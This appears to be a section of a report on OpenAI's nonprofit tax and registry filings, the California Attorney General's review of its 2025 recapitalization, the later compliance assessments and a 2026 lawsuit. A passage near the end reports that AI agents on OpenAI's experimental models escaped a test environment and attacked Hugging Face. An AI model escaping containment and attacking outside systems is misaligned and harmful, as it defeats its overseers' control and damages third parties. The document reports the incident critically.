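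The definition leaves out several things that people usually mean by independence. The company's side pays the directors who oversee the company, and the test allows this if the fee is reasonable. It also allows a director to own shares in a competitor or supplier, or to be a longtime friend of the chief executive. The test covers only the year of the return. Simo counted as independent for 2024 and became a senior OpenAI executive in 2025.

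Pay in equity is even harder to see. OpenAI reported that three people on its 2024 list took part in a plan that granted profits interests, which are rights to a share of a partnership's future growth. It reported their value as $0 because they would pay nothing if the business closed on the day they were granted. The form requires the names and amounts, but OpenAI supplied neither, so the pay table may leave out the most valuable part of some people's compensation.

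### The change in the mission statement

OpenAI has changed the mission statement on its Form 990 more than once. For 2020, it gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity. For 2022 and 2023, it gave its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and added a second sentence about developing safe AI responsibly and spreading its benefits widely. For 2024, OpenAI shortened the statement to one sentence, which gives the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

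Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, twenty days after the recapitalization. In the return, the old OpenAI Scholars programme appears as "OpenAI Foundation Scholars", which shows that OpenAI edited the text after the recapitalization to use its new name. The mission line therefore shows the wording OpenAI used in November 2025, and is not evidence that OpenAI dropped the earlier wording during 2024.

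The words about financial return had been useful to critics such as Public Citizen. A critic can argue that when OpenAI removed them, outsiders lost a standard for judging it, just as the operating company became a more conventional corporation.

An innocent explanation is also possible. OpenAI has used the new sentence as its mission since it published its charter in 2018, so it may simply have updated the return to match. OpenAI gave no reason for the change on Schedule O.

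The critics' case is stronger on profit than on safety. OpenAI removed "safely" from the mission line, but elsewhere in the return it still described the importance of building AI "that safely benefits humanity". It described its companies' work as "unencumbered by profit incentives" in the return for 2022. It dropped that phrase for 2023 and the phrase about profit in the mission line for 2024.

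The mission line, like the description of activities in the 2017 registration, has no legal force of its own. The new wording also did not end OpenAI's safety duties. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, accepts that a committee of the nonprofit's board kept responsibility for overseeing safety.

### Access to the governing documents

Schedule O (*Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ*) shows when OpenAI stopped offering its governing documents on request. The offer appears in the schedules for 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2022. OpenAI withdrew it in the 2023 return, signed on 13 November 2024. The filings do not show how OpenAI handled requests while the offer was in place.

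The 2018 schedule also shows why readers need access to the audited financial statements. OpenAI attributed an otherwise unexplained $3.4 million fall in net assets that year to an adjustment from those statements, and did not mention a transfer to the partnership. A reader can't tell what the adjustment was without the statements.

Federal law still requires a charity to provide its last three returns and its application for tax exemption. OpenAI has provided the application at least once, according to the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The application disclosed a $10 million loan from Altman. By the end of 2016, a few months after the application, the nonprofit's total liabilities were $92,657, so either the nonprofit had repaid the loan or Altman had turned it into a gift.

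A charity must also report whether it has made significant changes to its governing documents since its previous return. The IRS's examples include a new name, a new purpose or mission, and a change in the number or powers of the directors. For 2023 OpenAI answered "No". The upheaval on the board does not contradict that answer, because directors can join and leave without the rules for choosing them changing.

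For 2024 OpenAI answered "Yes" but explained only that it had changed its name. That explanation may be complete if the certificate already contained the new mission wording, but it leaves out the more important change if OpenAI rewrote its purpose clause or bylaws as part of the recapitalization. Delaware's Division of Corporations sells copies of certificate amendments, which would show whether the purpose clause changed. Delaware does not collect bylaws, so a reader would have to look for those in the Registry or ask OpenAI.

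## Using the filings in the Attorney General's review of the restructuring

On 9 January 2024, less than two months after the nonprofit's board removed Sam Altman and then reinstated him, Public Citizen (2024) asked California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to investigate whether he should seek to dissolve the nonprofit. It quoted the phrase about financial return from the 2017 registration and argued that a charity controlled by its own for-profit affiliate had abandoned that purpose. It also used the Form 990 for 2022 to put the nonprofit's assets at about $18.5 million, slightly below the return's total of $18.8 million.

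Public Citizen argued that the nonprofit's control of the company and its right to profits above the caps were worth far more than that sum. It said whoever took over control should pay a premium based on the value of the whole company, reportedly $86 billion at the time. Public Citizen couldn't tell what share of the company the nonprofit owned, and Schedule R would not have helped.

Public Citizen's request for dissolution had a legal problem because it cited sections of the Corporations Code that apply to corporations formed in California, and OpenAI is a Delaware corporation. The group's demand that the assets stay charitable didn't depend on dissolution, and it became the centre of the review.

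### The questions of December 2024

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, released on 28 October 2025, describes an investigation over "the last year and a half", which puts its start in about April 2024. The timing fits Public Citizen's letter but does not show that the letter prompted the investigation.

The earliest step known in any detail is a letter to OpenAI from deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin, dated 6 December 2024. According to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, Lamerdin asked about the restructuring plan, the transfer of assets out of the nonprofit and the assets' value, and wanted an answer by 8 January 2025. He cited as his authority the clauses of the certificate of incorporation that irrevocably dedicate the nonprofit's property to its charitable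 purpose.

OpenAI sent the certificate to the Registry in 2017, so Lamerdin's office already had a copy, though he may have taken the text from another source. He asked about things the yearly filings did not contain. Even the return for 2023, which OpenAI signed three weeks before his letter, left out the market value of the nonprofit's interest in the company. Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, had estimated the premium for control alone at $30 billion or more.

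### The argument from the charitable purpose

On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent Bonta the 29-page *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which the San Francisco Foundation hosts. The coalition asked him to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charitable assets and move them to an independent charity.

They used the filings mostly to establish preliminary points. They cited the 2017 registration and the California addresses on the Forms 990 to support their argument that California law applied, and they took a donations figure and a description of work OpenAI had done for its charitable purpose from the return for 2018.

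The legal argument rests on the certificate. When a charitable corporation accepts property, California courts treat the property as if a donor had given it for the corporation's declared purposes. The corporation must use it for those purposes, not for a different good cause. The petitioners' main example was *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), in which an appeal court held that a corporation that had long run a hospital could not use its assets to fund medical clinics. The court said the usefulness of the clinics was not the issue. By the same reasoning, if a charity rewrites its purpose, the property it already holds stays bound by the old wording.

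OpenAI rewrote its purpose in 2020 by amending the certificate. The petitioners learned of the amendment from a brief that Delaware's Attorney General filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The new purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also replaced its commitment to "seek to open source technology" with one to seek to distribute it. The petitioners argued that OpenAI could not use gifts made before the change, or the technology it had built with them, for the new purpose. Donors made 94% of their gifts before 2020, so on this view the old wording applies to almost everything they gave.

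The open-source clause is a weak basis for such a large claim because its wording left the directors so much discretion. The petitioners acknowledged meaningful arguments against open-source AI. Their argument about control was stronger. They accepted that the 2019 transfer of staff and technology to the partnership was technically acceptable, but only because the nonprofit kept control. The nonprofit would have lost that control under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024.

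The 2020 amendment shows that the mission wording on the return for 2024 was already in the certificate, so OpenAI did not have to change its purpose clause in 2025 to adopt it. OpenAI should have reported the amendment in its return for 2019 or 2020, under the question about changes to governing documents.

The petitioners had to rely on press reports for the size of the nonprofit's stake, which those reports put at 2% of profits until Microsoft reached its cap. They valued the charitable assets at a minimum of $97.4 billion, the amount a group led by Musk had offered in February 2025.

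### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI changed its plan before answering the petition. On 5 May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and ten days later its lawyers set out its position in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

OpenAI argued that the PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit, which would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time. It denied that any charitable asset had gone to private use. It wrote that in 2019 the nonprofit exchanged assets for a capped equity stake of equal value, on top of its right to the residual profits, and that an independent valuation commissioned by the board had set the price. OpenAI said the equity was still dedicated to charity.

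The returns for 2020 and 2024 don't include such a valuation. The interest's tiny book value doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, but a reader would need the valuation to judge whether the price was fair.

The claim about the mission is literally accurate. But OpenAI also explained that investors in the capped-profit company had accepted that the mission took precedence over profit, whereas a PBC's directors must balance the two. The mission could therefore stay the same but lose its priority over profit. OpenAI did not respond to the argument about the 2020 amendment.

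The reply does cite one yearly filing, the registration renewal of 30 November 2020. The petitioners had argued that OpenAI should have reported the 2019 transfer to the Attorney General under section 5913 of the Corporations Code, and OpenAI cited the renewal in responding that it had reported the new structure to his office. Judging by the date, this was the renewal for 2019. The RRF-1 that circulates publicly is for 2020, so anyone who wants to check OpenAI's statement needs the earlier one from the Registry.

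Even if the renewal describes the transfer fully, it does not answer the petitioners' point, because it came too late for the Attorney General to object. Section 5913 requires a corporation to give notice 20 days before disposing of substantially all its assets, and OpenAI had announced the partnership on 11 March 2019, more than 20 months before the renewal. The renewal may still show that OpenAI did not conceal the change. OpenAI might have argued that section 5913 binds only California corporations, but its lawyers chose not to debate which state's law applied.

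### The terms of the memorandum

The California Attorney General and OpenAI signed the memorandum on 27 October 2025, the day before the recapitalization closed. The Attorney General agreed not to object to the deal, and OpenAI agreed to a list of conditions. Delaware's Attorney General obtained nearly identical terms in a separate statement.

The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of shares called Class N. As long as it holds them, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors and can also remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or material assets, or weaken the rights of Class N. It also needs approval to issue more Class N shares or, with an exception for some acquisitions, other shares that vote on directors.

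The nonprofit can remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that shareholders can too, by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

Class N also separates control from ownership. As Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the nonprofit could sell its 26% stake and still control the board. A smaller shareholding on a future Form 990 will therefore not in itself mean that the nonprofit has less control.

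The memorandum contains no figure for the nonprofit's stake. Bonta accepted OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. The nonprofit gave up its right to profits above the caps in return for the 26% stake and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain could not judge whether this was a good exchange, because OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant covered. It also raised the concern that the warrant would reward the nonprofit for favouring speed over caution.

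Two other terms affect the charitable assets. The nonprofit must carry out the purpose in its certificate, and its mission remains the one "currently codified" there, which is the 2020 wording. The Attorney General did not make OpenAI restore the open-source clause. The PBC must also provide staff, technology and other support that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. Form 990 does not count donated services as revenue, so readers can look for this support on Schedule R instead.

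On safety and security, the memorandum restores the mission's priority over profit by requiring the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to approve or reject the PBC's actions in this area. It can stop a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but may not be a PBC director.

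Most directors of the PBC must be independent, and the PBC's board decides who qualifies. A director qualifies only if they have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. This test is broader than the Form 990 definition, but it has no fixed payment limits that outsiders could check. The nonprofit also had to have, within one year, a second director who, like Kolter, served only on its board.

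### Reporting duties the yearly forms lack

The California Attorney General also obtained information that OpenAI does not have to provide in its yearly filings.

| Duty under the memorandum | Nearest item in the yearly forms |
|---|---|
| The PBC publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | A description of the nonprofit's own programmes on Form 990 |
| Members of a nonprofit board committee are available to meet the Attorney General's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter | None |
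| The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new PBC mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | A Form 990 question about past changes to the nonprofit's own governing documents |
| OpenAI provides the contract behind the safety committee's right of approval, and any material amendments | None |
| The nonprofit gives advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority | None |

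The biggest difference between the yearly filings and the memorandum is timing. A deal that the nonprofit made in January 2026 might not appear in a filing until November 2027. Under the memorandum, the Attorney General learns of the most important changes before they happen and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine them. He cannot veto the changes, so if OpenAI went ahead over his objection, he would have to go to court.

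These duties do less for the public. The annual report on the mission is the only item in the table that OpenAI must publish.

### Whether the Attorney General relied on the yearly filings

No public source shows that the California Attorney General used OpenAI's registry filings in his review of the restructuring. In the memorandum, he states that he is "expressly and solely relying" on OpenAI's representations and on the information that OpenAI and its advisers provided during the review. The memorandum does not mention the RRF-1 or Form 990.

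OpenAI may have included copies of its returns in that information, and its reply to the petition drew the Attorney General's attention to the 2020 renewal, but neither would show that a yearly filing influenced his decision. The certificate of incorporation clearly did matter, since Lamerdin cited it at the start and the memorandum uses it to define the nonprofit's mission. The 2017 founding papers that OpenAI sent to the Registry are therefore much more likely to have played a part in the review than anything it filed there later.

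The reliance clause also protects the Attorney General, because his promise not to object depends on OpenAI having left out no material facts. A coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups has already tried to use this condition, asking Bonta to revisit the deal because of evidence from the trial in Musk's lawsuit (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, press release, 6 May 2026). Members said the evidence suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts from him. They wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the PBC offered shares to the public.

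### Compliance after a year

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain said the outcome was much better than OpenAI's original plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. It named five things to watch: how directors handled their duties to two boards, whether the nonprofit appointed an independent chief executive, whether it appointed another director with relevant expertise, whether the safety committee got staff, and how much OpenAI disclosed.

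Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 commitments in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight. "Presumed compliant" often meant only that there was no public sign of a breach. For example, the commitment on meetings with the Attorney General received this rating, although nothing about the meetings is public.

It rated three commitments "potentially noncompliant": putting the mission first on safety, providing resources to the nonprofit, and having a majority of independent directors. The safety rating rests largely on events of July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The attack is strong evidence of poor safeguards, but it does not show what the directors considered when they made safety decisions. The committee also appears to have used its powers,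 since Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model.

At the time of the September review, the PBC had published no report on its mission, and the nonprofit had neither a chief executive nor the required second director. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline.

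The *OpenAI Report Card* of October 2026 appears to come from EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that wrote to Bonta in May. The report quotes "our" letter to him from that month, in words that closely match the coalition's press release. It concludes that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for control but not their intent, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board.

Two statements in the *OpenAI Report Card* need correcting against the documents. The report card says OpenAI removed safety from its mission as part of the restructuring. This seems to refer to the mission line on Form 990, because the certificate had contained the newer mission since 2020, along with a reference to developing the technology safely. The report card also says the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly. The memorandum requires the PBC to provide resources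 the nonprofit reasonably needs, but sets no staffing level for the committee.

Their concern about conflicts of interest has more substance. They point to a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold shares. The RRF-1 question about directors' financial interests covers the charity's own dealings, so a contract with the operating company could fall outside it. The contract may still count under the federal test of independence, so the number of independent directors on the next returns is worth checking.

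OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to either assessment. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, gave some indication of its view when he testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objected that his testimony ignored the nonprofit's duty to oversee safety.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

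The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its cover, neither of them charity law: the unfair competition statute, which also covers deceptive business practices, and the statute that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. In the opening paragraphs, Bonta treats the nonprofit and the PBC together as "OpenAI", a leading AI business, and does not use the nonprofit's charitable status, the memorandum or any Registry filing. Confirming that these play no part in the case would require searching the full complaint for the Supervision Act and the word "charitable".

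The suit is compatible with the memorandum, which preserves both sides' rights in other litigation. OpenAI agreed in the memorandum to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations before their regular meetings, but the suit suggests that the new reporting duties have not given him all the information he wants. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

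Because the nonprofit is a defendant, the case could eventually appear on its RRF-1, under the question about penalties and judgments paid from the charity's funds.
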